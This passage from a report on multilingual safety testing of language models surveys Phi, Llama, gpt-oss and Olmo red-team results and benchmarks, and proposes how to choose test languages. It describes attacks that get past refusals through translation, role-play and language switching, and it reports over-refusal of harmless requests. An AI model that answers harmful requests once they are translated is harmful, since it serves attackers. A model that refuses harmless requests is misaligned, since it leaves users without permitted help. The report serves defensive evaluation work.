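A model can know other languages even if its developers did not curate multilingual data for it. Microsoft later ran the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages, and it got 53.5% right. Even with a perfect score in English, it would have averaged about 49% in the other languages. Phi-3 could evidently understand many requests in languages that the red team had not tried.

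### Phi-3.5: tests by fluent speakers

Microsoft announced two multilingual successors in August 2024, Phi-3.5-mini and the larger Phi-3.5-MoE. The red team tested Phi-3.5-MoE for violent content, sexual content and hate speech in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, with English as a baseline. There was little precedent for such testing in several languages, so Microsoft had fluent speakers do it by hand.

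The testers gave the model translations of the same harmful requests, combined well-known jailbreaks with requests it normally refused, and tried to draw out harmful content through role-play over several turns. Some of the role-play used situations specific to Dutch or Chinese culture.

The model behaved similarly in all four languages. It usually refused direct requests and resisted the common jailbreaks. It refused slightly more often in English, but the red team found no significant difference in the amount of harmful content. Role-play produced harmful content in every language, including English. So did the culturally specific scenarios, but the model gave similar content when the testers used English.

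The model often refused in English even when the request was in another language. A user who can't read English may not know why the model refused, or even that it did. These refusals also fit the evidence that safety training in English carries over through a signal that several languages share.

Microsoft didn't publish the number of prompts or the failure rates for this exercise, so it's unclear how small a difference between languages the testers could have detected.

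The table gives figures for the automated tests. In one test, GPT-4 held simulated conversations with the model to see whether it would continue harmful text, and rated the severity of each answer from 0 to 7. The table shows the share of answers rated 3 or higher. It also shows refusal rates on the roughly 2,800 harmful prompts per language from *All Languages Matter*. The comparison model is Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters).

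| Language | Harmful continuations, Phi-3.5-MoE | Harmful continuations, Mistral Nemo | Refusals, Phi-3.5-MoE | Refusals, Mistral Nemo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.4% | 2.5% | not given | not given |
| Chinese | 0.7% | 2.6% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| French | 1.0% | 3.4% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| German | 1.0% | 2.7% | 88.0% | 86.5% |
| Italian | 0.9% | 2.3% | not given | not given |
| Japanese | 0.8% | 2.4% | 71.4% | 67.3% |
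| Portuguese | 1.7% | 2.6% | not given | not given |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 2.6% | 87.8% | 85.3% |

Microsoft compared Phi-3.5 with Mistral Nemo in each language and found that Phi-3.5 continued harmful text less often. But both Phi-3.5 models did so more often in other languages than in English. Phi-3.5-MoE's rate averaged 1.0% across the seven other languages, compared with 0.4% in English. For Phi-3.5-mini, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. Mistral Nemo's rates were higher but nearly equal, at 2.7% and 2.5%. Phi-3.5's safety training may therefore have worked better in English than in other languages, although the rates are so low that chance could explain part of the difference.

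The refusal rates differ much more. Phi-3.5-MoE refused 88% of the prompts in Spanish but only 66% in Chinese. With 2,800 prompts per language, a 22-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Yet the red team had found similar behaviour in these two languages.

Both results may be right. A model can answer some of these prompts safely without refusing, so a lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers. Mistral Nemo also refused less often in Chinese and Japanese, which suggests the translations or GPT-4's grading may have contributed to the lower rate. Fluent speakers could have settled the question by reading a sample of the Chinese answers that weren't refusals.

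In another automated test, two Phi-3.5 models rated the toxicity of about 1,000 prompts per language, and Microsoft compared their ratings with those of human reviewers. It measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In the seven languages other than English, the larger model scored between 0.25 and 0.38, and the smaller one between 0.16 and 0.21. The larger model was better at recognising toxic text in every language, but neither was good at it.

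Microsoft acknowledged that it had not extensively tested medium- or low-resource languages, and that safety training in English might transfer less well to them. The fluent speakers had covered three languages with plenty of digital text. The risk is probably greatest in languages that a model has only partly learned, and few of those are likely to be among the languages with the most text.

### Phi-4: more languages, narrower scope

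Microsoft had already put considerable effort into other languages when it returned to a mainly English model with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes adding multilingual text so that the model could handle languages such as German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi and Japanese. The developers took documents from Common Crawl and Wikipedia, sorted them with a classifier that covers 176 languages, and filtered them for quality. They also switched to a tokenizer with better multilingual support and used examples in 40 languages in post-training.

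Microsoft's *Phi-4 Model Card* (2024) reports that about 8% of the data is multilingual. If that means 8% of the 9.8 trillion training tokens, Phi-4 was trained on about 780 billion multilingual tokens, roughly as many as Llama 3.

Phi-4 scored 80.6% on the multilingual mathematics problems where Phi-3 had scored 53.5%, either because of the extra text or because of something else about the new model. But according to its model card, Phi-4 "is not intended to support multilingual use".

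The safety work included automated tests and two weeks of red-teaming, in which testers imitated ordinary and hostile users. Neither the report nor the model card states which languages any of this work was done in. Abdin and colleagues also don't state whether any of the safety examples were in the 40 languages used in post-training.

The work involved is an unlikely reason for leaving out other languages altogether. One of the automated tests for Phi-4 measured how often the model continued harmful text, and Microsoft had already extended an earlier version of that test to at least seven other languages for Phi-3.5. Testing in those languages again would have required little new work, and Microsoft may have done so without publishing the results.

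Nearly a year later, Microsoft (2025) published a summary of Phi-4's training data that repeats the 8% figure but doesn't list the languages. Anyone who wants to test the model's safety in other languages therefore has to start from the seven that the technical report gives as examples.

Phi-4-mini, a smaller model from early 2025, shows that a model's intended use can differ from what its training emphasized. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) reports that a greater emphasis on code reduced the multilingual share of the training data and made the model worse in languages other than English. Yet Microsoft's *Phi 4 mini instruct* model card describes a model for "broad multilingual commercial and research use", and NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists 23 supported languages on its page. A tester guided by intended use would test Phi-4-mini in all 23 languages but Phi-4 only in English.

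### Llama: a growing list and a larger remainder

Meta was unusually open about the languages in Llama 2. It reported that 89.7% of the pre-training data was English and that 8.4% had no identified language, partly because it included computer code. German was next, at 0.17%. In the model card, Meta listed use in languages other than English as out of scope and said it had tested the model in English.

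Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so even German's 0.17% share came to 3.4 billion tokens. This limit was therefore less safe than the small percentages made it look. Shen and colleagues found that the chat version had a following rate of about 91% across a group of high-resource languages that included Chinese, which had even less training text than German.

Meta kept the English-only scope for Llama 3 in April 2024 and again tested in English, although this time it had deliberately added text in more than 30 other languages to the training data. For Llama 3.1, a closely related family of models released three months later, it measured harmful answers and over-refusal in each of the eight supported languages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that safety knowledge in English did not readily transfer to other languages, and that Meta needed good safety examples in each one.

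Meta trained Llama 4 on 200 languages and supports 12 of them. That leaves 188 unsupported, up from about 30 in Llama 3. Some of the 188 probably have too little text for the model to be useful in them. If developers use the model in any of the others, Meta makes them responsible for doing so safely, as it did with Llama 3.1.

This is a reasonable way to divide the work when a company builds a product in, say, Polish, because the company has Polish speakers and knows what its users will ask. It works less well for languages that nobody has chosen to add. Meta can better judge which of the 188 languages need testing because it can look up how much text the model saw in each, while an outside developer has to estimate it.

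### gpt-oss: exam results in 14 languages

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with knowledge exams in other languages but didn't publish safety results for those languages. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports both models' exam scores in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning effort, the larger model scored between 80.9% and 85.9% in 12 of them and lower in Swahili and Yoruba.

Since guessing gives about 25%, the share of answers that a model knows, if it guesses at random on the rest, is

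known share = (score − 25%) / 75%.

| Language | gpt-oss-120b, score | gpt-oss-120b, known share | gpt-oss-20b, score | gpt-oss-20b, known share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 90.0% | 87% | 85.3% | 80% |
| Spanish | 85.9% | 81% | 81.2% | 75% |
| Hindi | 82.2% | 76% | 78.8% | 72% |
| Bengali | 80.9% | 75% | 77.1% | 69% |
| Swahili | 72.3% | 63% | 60.7% | 48% |
| Yoruba | 62.4% | 50% | 50.1% | 33% |

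Both models can therefore understand many questions in Yoruba, though the larger model's Yoruba score fell from 62.4% to 49.7% at low reasoning effort.

The safety tests used two sets of requests for content that OpenAI disallows. On the older and easier set, the larger model avoided unsafe answers at least 96.7% of the time in every category. On the harder set, which consists of long conversations, the rate ranged from 69.2% for non-violent illegal activity to 96.7% for sexual content involving minors. Against known jailbreaks, the rate was about 98% or higher.

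OpenAI doesn't say which languages these tests use. The harder set is meant to resemble real use of its products, so it could well include other languages. But a combined score can hide a failure in one language. If 2% of the conversations were in Swahili and the model gave unsafe answers in every one, the overall score would fall by only about 2 points.

### Olmo 3: English by filtering

The Allen Institute for AI went further than the other developers to keep Olmo 3 English. Besides filtering web pages, Ettinger and colleagues ran a language detector on their collection of academic PDFs and kept only those in English. They later removed non-English documents that the detector had missed. They used only the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia.

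Olmo 3's developers also filtered the examples for post-training, removing answers in which 5% or more of the characters were Chinese. Developers increasingly train on text written by other models, and a filter for web pages can't catch other languages that enter the training data this way. The later stages of Olmo 3's training included reasoning examples from QwQ, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. A multilingual model can slip into another language partway through an answer, and a new model trained on its answers may learn to do the same.

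The model card for the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* lists English as the model's language and reports a single safety score of 89.5, without naming the languages tested. This score is higher than those of the seven other models compared, so it would reassure someone choosing a model for an English product.

A model whose training data was filtered for English will probably be weaker in other languages, but the filtering doesn't show that the model is safe in them. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), attacks on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model succeeded 8% of the time in Dutch and 27% in Belarusian. The success rate for gpt-oss was near zero in most languages, but it refused many harmless requests.

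Olmo 3's developers have released the training data, so anyone can count how much text in other languages got through the filters.

### The case for testing only in English

Few people can both speak a given language fluently and test a model for safety. Even Microsoft's red team covered only three languages besides English for Phi-3.5. Repeating Phi-4's two weeks of red-teaming in each of its 40 post-training languages, one after another, would take a team more than a year and a half, which a small developer can't do.

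English tests also find many of the weaknesses that exist in other languages. Phi-3.5's most serious problem, its susceptibility to role-play, appeared in English as well as in the three other languages. If most users write in English, extra days of testing in English may prevent more harm than the same number of days in Dutch. But more testing in English would never find failures that occur because a model doesn't recognise a harmful request in another language.

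A developer who worries that publishing results in a language suggests support for it can list tested languages separately from supported ones in the model card. A warning that the model failed its tests in Swahili is also unlikely to encourage people to use it in Swahili.

The best argument for English-only testing applies to models with downloadable weights. Anyone with enough skill can retrain such a model so that it stops refusing in any language. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. It trained versions of the larger model to comply with unsafe requests, taught them more about biology or hacking, and measured how much they could help an attacker. It concluded that these versions didn't reach its threshold for high capability in either area.

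A person who switches to Yoruba to avoid a refusal gets no more help than the versions OpenAI tested would give in English, where the model is more capable. OpenAI's test therefore gives a rough upper limit on the danger from biological and cyber attacks in every language.

But this argument covers only determined attackers and only the harms that OpenAI measured. It doesn't cover someone who asks about self-harm in Swahili and gets a dangerous answer. It also doesn't apply to products that a company hosts on its own servers, because users of those products can't retrain the model but can easily change languages.

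### The case for going by ability

OpenAI argues that tests of an open model should include a reasonable range of ways malicious people could modify it. It simulated an attacker who retrained the model using technical expertise, specialist data and a large computing budget. Translating a prompt takes none of these, so a developer who prepares for retraining but not for translation is ignoring an easier attack.

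A model's intended use also doesn't reliably predict how it will behave. Phi-4 and Llama 2 both had abilities beyond their stated scope, and users could not learn from the developers how safe the models were in languages outside that scope.

Developers usually have some evidence of which languages a model can use, because multilingual exams and mathematics tests are already common in model reports. OpenAI, for example, measured gpt-oss's knowledge of Yoruba before releasing the model. A developer that has shown its model can answer questions in 14 languages needs a reason not to test whether it also refuses harmful requests in those languages.

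One serious drawback of using ability as the criterion is that it could apply to a very large number of languages. A model trained on 200 languages may have some ability in most of them, and no developer can run a full set of safety tests in each. A workable rule has to set the level of ability that requires a test and allow for tests of different sizes.

### A rule for when to test

The share of requests that get a relevant answer, called the following rate, is an upper limit on the attack success rate. If a model gives relevant answers to only 1% of requests in a language, at most 1% of its answers can be harmful. This suggests that developers could choose the highest attack success rate they would accept and test safety in every language where the following rate exceeds it.

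Suppose a developer would accept a model that answers up to 2% of harmful requests in another language. The developer can first estimate how often the model gives relevant answers to harmless requests in that language, such as everyday questions about cooking or repairs, which takes no expertise in safety. The model will probably understand harmful requests no better, since they may contain rarer words. If it gives relevant answers to 40% of the harmless requests, the language needs a safety test. If it answers none of 200, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, and the developer can leave the language out of safety testing.

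Exam results can give a first indication of whether a model needs safety tests in a language. Even the smaller gpt-oss model seems able to answer a third of the questions in Yoruba without guessing, far above any limit a developer is likely to accept. By this rule, both gpt-oss models need safety tests in all 14 languages. A low exam score is less conclusive, because a model may fail hard academic questions and still follow simple requests.

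The first safety test can be small. If the attack success rate in a language is 10%, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to 50 harmful prompts is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. That chance rises to about 8% if the rate is 5%, and to more than half if it is 1%. Fifty prompts are therefore enough to find the languages with serious problems, but not to show that a language meets a limit of 2%, which would take about 150 prompts without a single harmful answer.

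Suppose the check with harmless requests finds that the hypothetical English assistant is above the limit in 22 of its 30 other languages. Fifty prompts in each of the 22 would produce 1,100 answers. At two minutes per answer, reading them would take about 37 hours in total, or less than two hours per language. The developer would also have to get the prompts translated and find 22 people to read the answers. This would take money and effort, but very little for a company that has just trained a model on 10 trillion tokens.

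Intended use still matters for deciding how thoroughly to test. Supported languages, and unsupported ones that turn out to have many users, need the same tests as English, including long conversations and attempts by fluent speakers to get around the safeguards. For other languages, the small test is enough unless it finds harmful answers or far more refusals of harmless requests than in English.

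A developer should repeat the check after any change that could affect the model's abilities or its refusals:

- **New training text.** More text in a language can make the model able to use it for the first time. This applies to text that leaks in as well as to text that the developer adds.
- **New post-training.** Even harmless examples can weaken refusals, so a company that adapts an open model can't rely on the original developer's results.
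- **New settings.** More reasoning effort raised the larger gpt-oss model's score in Yoruba by almost 13 points, which could be enough to push a weaker language over the limit.

Some products don't need these tests. If a program only summarises a company's own English manuals and never receives text from users, nobody can send it a request in another language. A chatbot that blocks other languages might not need them either, but only once its developer has measured how often the block fails, including on messages that mix languages.

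## Choosing test languages and preparing the prompts

The hypothetical English assistant understands 22 of its 30 other languages well enough to need safety tests in them. Its developer can run a small test in each but probably not a full one, so it has to test some languages more thoroughly than others. Each test prompt also has to be a request for the same harmful thing in every language, and translation doesn't guarantee that.

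### Deciding which languages get a full test

A developer can choose the languages in five steps:

1. Measure ability. Leave out languages that fall below the limit for safety testing.
2. Count likely users. The product's own users are a better guide than the number of speakers worldwide. An English assistant sold in the United States will get far more messages in Spanish than in Bengali.
3. Cover different scripts and language families. Testers learn more about Portuguese from a test in Spanish than they do about Thai.
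4. Ask people who know the region about local threats, such as an armed group that recruits in the language or weak controls on dangerous materials.
5. Look for likely weakness. The main suspects are languages that the model has only partly learned.

Choosing test languages by number of users favours large languages, while choosing them by where the model is likely to be weak often favours small ones. Reserving a few places in the test set for each criterion is simpler than combining all the criteria into one score.

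The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, suggests similar criteria in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief on tests involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It proposes three tiers of languages. Developers would run full evaluations in priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. They would run basic evaluations in a second group. Low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some targeted research.

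The brief doesn't specify how many languages belong in each tier or what the minimum should be. The tiers also give the least testing to low-resource languages, where safety training is often weakest. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants broader coverage for adversarial testing, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, attackers aren't limited to the languages they speak, so they can pick one that hardly anyone uses with the product.

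Suppose a developer tests six of 22 languages, and each language independently has a 10% chance of a serious weakness. The chance that at least one of the 16 untested languages has such a weakness is about 81% (1 − 0.9^16). A small test in all 22 languages would probably protect better against attackers than a thorough test in six.

### Whether web text predicts failure

If models failed most often in languages with little text on the web, developers could rank languages by risk from public statistics. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) tested this idea in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* on the 24 official languages of the European Union, whose shares of Common Crawl ranged from 44% for English to 0.004% for Maltese.

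For each language, the researchers took 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that merely looked harmful, and translated them with Google Translate. They put the prompts to five leading models of the time, and GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as accepted, rejected or unclear. For each model, they then fitted the equation

probability of accepting a harmful prompt = 1 / (1 + e^−(β0 + β1 × log share)).

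A negative β1 means that the model accepts harmful prompts more often in languages with less web text. The table gives β1, its p-value corrected for multiple tests, and the rates that the fitted equations predict for a language with 1% of web text.

| Model | β1 | p-value | Harmful prompts accepted | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 0.66 | 1.0% | 71% |
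| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 0.66 | 1.3% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | under 0.001 | 6.2% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.06 | 0.66 | 4.4% | 55% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | under 0.001 | 7.4% | 39% |

The relation was significant only for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-4o's fitted rate rises from about 4% at English's share of web text to 13% at Maltese's. No model refused harmless prompts significantly more often in languages with less text.

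Claude and Gemini accepted only about one harmful prompt in 100, too few to show whether they accept more in languages with less web text, and they refused most of the harmless prompts too. Llama is a better counterexample, since it accepted several times as many harmful prompts and still showed no increase in languages with less web text. The study included only three languages with less than 0.1% of web text (Latvian, Irish and Maltese), so we can't conclude much from it about rarer ones.

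Later results also conflict. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that the share of harmful prompts that Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse rose from about 8% in high-resource languages to over 70% in the lowest-resource groups. But *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested models that process both images and text, found almost no difference, with average attack success rates of 39.3% in high-resource languages and 40.0% in the others. English is also not always the safest language. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) tested models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small gave the most unsafe answers in English.

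Low ability may explain some of the mixed results. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found low attack success rates in several low-resource languages because the models failed to follow the requests, not because they refused more often. Web text is therefore probably a better guide once a developer has removed the languages the model can't use.

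### Keeping the harm in a translated prompt

Kanepajs and colleagues also checked some of their translations by hand. GPT-4o had accepted 19 of 256 harmful prompts in Latvian, but they found that translation had made two of the 19 harmless. In one, a question about exploiting disadvantaged people had become one about benefiting from their strengths, and GPT-4o had replied with advice on diverse hiring. Removing both from the 19 lowers the acceptance rate from 7.4% to 6.6%.

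The check covered only accepted prompts, so it couldn't show how many of the other 237 had also lost their meaning. A garbled prompt that the model doesn't understand makes the model look safer than it is. Translation software tends to make more mistakes in languages with little text, and these mistakes could create or hide a relation between the amount of web text in a language and failure.

Researchers have since used several ways to catch bad translations:

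- **Reading every prompt.** For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), native speakers read all 440 machine-translated test prompts in each language and rewrote the inaccurate ones.
- **Reading a sample.** The team behind *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, had reviewers check 50 to 100 prompts per language. It told translators to flag phrases they couldn't translate instead of toning them down. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) combined native speakers' ratings of 50 prompts per language with automatic quality scores.
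- **Comparing translation systems.** Friedrich and colleagues had 15,000 prompts per language. They translated with three systems, let one scoring model pick the best version and used another to validate the choice. They dropped a prompt if no version was good enough.
- **Asking other language models.** In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), two models judged between 86.5% and 100% of the translated requests to be adequate. The researchers also repeated part of the test with a different translator to see whether the results changed.

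Even if a sample of 50 prompts contains no bad translations, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. This is too high for a test meant to show an attack success rate below 2%. With only 50 to 150 prompts per language, a developer can have a speaker of that language read them all.

The speaker needs to judge whether the prompt is still harmful, as well as whether its grammar is right. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* used a five-point scale that covers both. A prompt scores 3 if it is clumsy but still recognisably harmful, and lower if the harmful request may be partly lost. A score of 3 is a sensible minimum, since real users also write clumsily.

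Relying on automatic checks can also skew the choice of languages. Friedrich and colleagues chose theirs partly because good translation systems existed for them. Such languages are likely to have plenty of text, and models are often safest in them.

### Translated, adapted and native prompts

Even a perfectly translated English benchmark tests for the harms that concern English speakers. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated benchmarks inherit the kinds of harm in their English source. It instead defines 25 country-specific types of harm for each country it covers, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws.

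| Prompts | How people make them | Main use | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translated | translate an English prompt | comparing languages on the same requests | miss harms that have no English counterpart |
| Adapted | keep the request but use local people, places or institutions | finding failures that depend on local details | a local detail can make the request more or less serious |
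| Native | have speakers write new prompts | finding local harms in natural wording | rates aren't comparable between languages |

The Aya Red-teaming dataset contains native prompts. People wrote harmful prompts directly in eight languages and labelled each harm as global or local. Native prompts are slow to write, especially for specialised dangers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a test about biological weapons needs people with both native fluency and expertise in biology.

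The Forum prefers native prompts and warns against relying only on translated ones. But native prompts can't show whether a model is less safe in Hindi than in English. If it fails on 12% of Hindi prompts and 4% of English ones, the Hindi prompts may simply be harder to refuse. A developer needs translations to measure the gap between languages, and native prompts as well to learn how the model will treat Hindi speakers.

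### MSafeTemp: 200 requests in 60 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* introduced MSafeTemp in October 2026, a dataset that allows a direct comparison of translated and adapted prompts. Its developers took 200 English requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. A language model turned each one into a template with blanks for the harmful terms and translated the templates into 59 other languages. It then filled the blanks in three ways: with generic harmful terms, harmful terms from the local culture, or harmless terms.

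Each request had three wordings per language, and each wording had up to five sets of terms. This gave 173,743 harmful prompts with generic terms, along with 29,598 harmless controls. There were far fewer adapted prompts because a local term fitted only 27% of the templates.

Because the controls closely match the harmful prompts, a model that refuses a control is more likely to be overcautious than to be reacting to a difference in style. Testers could also use the controls to check comprehension.

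Safety experts who spoke the languages made 600 judgements on 440 of the prompts. On five-point scales, the prompts averaged 4.43 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They called 19% of the "harmless" labels wrong and were unsure about or skipped the rest. The experts covered 11 languages, all European except Chinese, with one or two people per language. Nobody checked the prompts in Swahili, Yoruba or Bengali, where translation errors are more likely.

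The table gives attack success rates for eight models in the first four columns and over-refusal on the harmless controls in the last. The English templates went through the same rewriting as the translated prompts, so comparing their columns shows the effect of language alone more clearly.

| Model | Original English | English templates | Translated | Adapted | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
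| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

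Olmo 3.1 32B passed the English test perfectly but had the highest rate on translated prompts. Llama 3.3 70B did better on the translated prompts, with its rate falling from 13.0% to 5.3%. Most of that drop came from rewriting the English prompts as templates, which lowered the rate to 8.0% before any translation.

The average also hides large differences between languages. Llama's rate was 0.4% in Dutch but 16.0% in Yoruba and 14.5% in Japanese, both higher than in English.

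The researchers repeated the test with 500 prompts from another collection in 44 languages. Olmo's rate again rose after translation, from 2.8% on the original English prompts to 10.7%. Gemma's rate also rose, from 0.8% to 3.2%, although it had fallen on the first set. Whether a model's rate rises or falls after translation can therefore depend on the prompts, so a developer shouldn't rely on a single collection.

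gpt-oss-20b answered almost no harmful prompts in any language, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless controls. Some of those controls may not really be harmless. If the 19% that the experts called mislabelled were typical, and the model had refused all of them, it would still have refused about 16% of the rest. It also refused 36.3% of the controls in English, so its caution isn't specific to other languages.

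**Adapted prompts led to different failures.** They had lower attack success rates than translated prompts for most models, perhaps because the researchers had also reworded the sentences around the local terms. To test the effect of the terms alone, they kept the rest of the wording fixed and compared generic and local terms on two models in 12 languages. Apertus 8B failed on 11.2% of prompts with generic terms and 13.1% with local ones, while Olmo failed on 14.0% and 13.3%. But the failures were often on different requests. When a model failed with only one kind of term, it was the local kind about 45% of the time. Local details are therefore worth testing even if they don't raise the average failure rate.

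**Small changes in a prompt can determine whether a model gives a harmful answer.** Olmo gave a harmful answer for 13.7% of the templates when the researchers tried only one set of terms, and at least one harmful answer for 34.8% when they tried all the sets. Testing a single version of each request can estimate the average rate of harmful answers, but it will miss many requests that a model sometimes answers.

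**A language's share of web text predicted attack success well for Olmo, but less well for Llama 3.3 70B.** Across the 23 EU languages other than English, the rank correlation between the web shares that Kanepajs and colleagues listed and the attack success rates in these results is −0.78 for Olmo and −0.46 for Llama.

Even for Olmo, a language's share of web text leaves much of the difference between languages unexplained. Romanian, Hungarian and Greek each make up about 0.6% of web text, but Olmo's rate was 5.3% in Romanian, 21.9% in Hungarian and 24.4% in Greek. Romanian is closely related to French, Italian and Spanish, where Olmo did well. Hungarian belongs to a different language family, and Greek has its own script. This supports choosing test languages from different families and scripts. Poor translation may also have contributed to the Greek result, since the Greek prompts got the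 lowest rating for naturalness (3.38, from a single expert).

### What the spread means for models built mainly for English

Olmo 3.1 and gpt-oss were both trained mainly on English text, and neither gave a harmful answer to any of the 200 original English requests. When the requests were translated, one model answered harmfully 13.7% of the time and the other 0.4%. The developer of a mostly English model therefore can't predict its safety in other languages from its English results or from a description of its training data.

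Olmo's English-filtered corpus may not explain its result, because the models also differ in size, safety training and willingness to refuse. OpenAI hasn't published gpt-oss's training data, so nobody outside the company can compare how much Greek or Bengali the two models were trained on. gpt-oss-20b also comes from the same family as the model that graded the answers, which could have biased the grading in its favour.

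Post-training substantially changed attack success rates within the Olmo family, even with the same pre-training corpus. Olmo 3 7B had an average attack success rate of 15.4% after its developers' supervised fine-tuning and 21.5% after they had finished post-training. The MSafeTemp team's safety training then cut the rate to 2.9%.

The corpus could still help explain why Olmo is safer in some languages than in others. Researchers could count the tokens of each of the 59 other languages in its public training data and compare the counts with the attack success rates. The model and its post-training would be the same for every language, but the languages would differ in script, family and translation quality. Isolating the effect of the corpus would require two models that differed only in their training text.

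### A test plan for the English assistant

The plan below uses full tests in six languages and small tests in the other 16. The named languages are examples, and the developer should choose the actual ones based on its own measurements of ability and use.

| Languages | Reason | Harmful translated prompts | Matched harmless prompts | Native harmful prompts | Total answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
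| English | baseline | 150 | 150 | 0 | 300 |
| Spanish, Chinese | many likely users | 150 each | 150 each | 50 each | 700 |
| Bengali, Swahili | likely weakness | 150 each | 150 each | 50 each | 700 |
| One language chosen with regional experts | local threat | 150 | 150 | 50 | 350 |
| One language drawn at random | a check on the other choices | 150 | 150 | 50 | 350 |
| The other 16 | coverage against attackers | 50 each | 50 each | 0 | 1,600 |

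That makes 4,000 answers, which take about 133 hours to read at two minutes each. Running the model costs little by comparison. Kanepajs and colleagues paid about $135 for 24,000 answers from five commercial models.

The 150 harmful prompts should be 150 different requests. Several wordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so 50 requests in three wordings would provide less evidence. The requests should be the same in every language, and the small tests should use a fixed set of 50 of them, so that results are comparable across all 23 languages, including English.

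The English prompts need the same preparation as the translated ones. If the developer rewords the prompts before translating them, the English test should use the reworded versions too, because rewording alone changed Llama's rate by five points in MSafeTemp.

Speakers should read all the translated prompts before the test to confirm that the harmful prompts are still harmful and the controls are harmless, and replace any that fail. Reading 3,400 prompts at a minute each would take about 57 hours. Speakers should write the native prompts about local institutions and concerns, using dialect or mixing languages where local users do. The results for the native prompts should be kept separate from those for the translated prompts.

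The developer could take some prompts from MSafeTemp, which covers 60 languages. But the dataset is public and includes model refusals, so later models may have trained on it and learned to refuse those specific prompts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping test sets private and replacing them regularly.

A full test has enough prompts to check the 2% limit and would usually reveal a large gap between languages. If the true rates of harmful answers were 2% in English and 10% in Bengali, the developer could expect about three such answers in English and 15 in Bengali. If the rates were 2% and 5%, the difference would be hard to tell from chance.

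In the 16 languages with small tests, any of three results should lead to further work:

- If the assistant gives even one harmful answer, the developer runs the rest of the full test in that language.
- If it refuses at least ten more of the 50 harmless prompts than in English, a speaker checks whether those prompts look harmful in translation. If they don't, the developer runs the full test.
- If it gives relevant answers to fewer than half of the harmless prompts, a speaker checks the translations again before anyone accepts a low attack success rate as good news.

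Requiring the full test after a single harmful answer is a strict rule. Even if the true attack success rate were only 1% in all 16 languages, about six of them would produce at least one harmful answer in the small test. Completing the full test in those six would add 1,500 answers and 50 hours of reading. A developer who can't do that much extra work could wait for a second harmful answer before running the full test, but would then miss a language with a true rate of 5% about 28% of the time, compared with 8% under the stricter rule.

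## Scoring the answers and finding the cause of a failure

Testers usually summarize a model's answers in each language with one attack success rate. This treats every answer without harmful content as a failed attack, whether the model refused, misunderstood the request or produced nonsense. Only a refusal is good evidence that safety training works. Testers also tend to blame the model for every answer marked harmful, though a bad translation or a mistaken judge may be responsible.

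### Refusals, misunderstandings and nonsense

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models harmful prompts in English and several African languages. Another language model labelled each answer as harmful, refused or deflected (neither harmful nor a refusal). The table shows results for four of the models, with the African-language results averaged over six languages.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Deflected, English | Deflected, African |
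| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |

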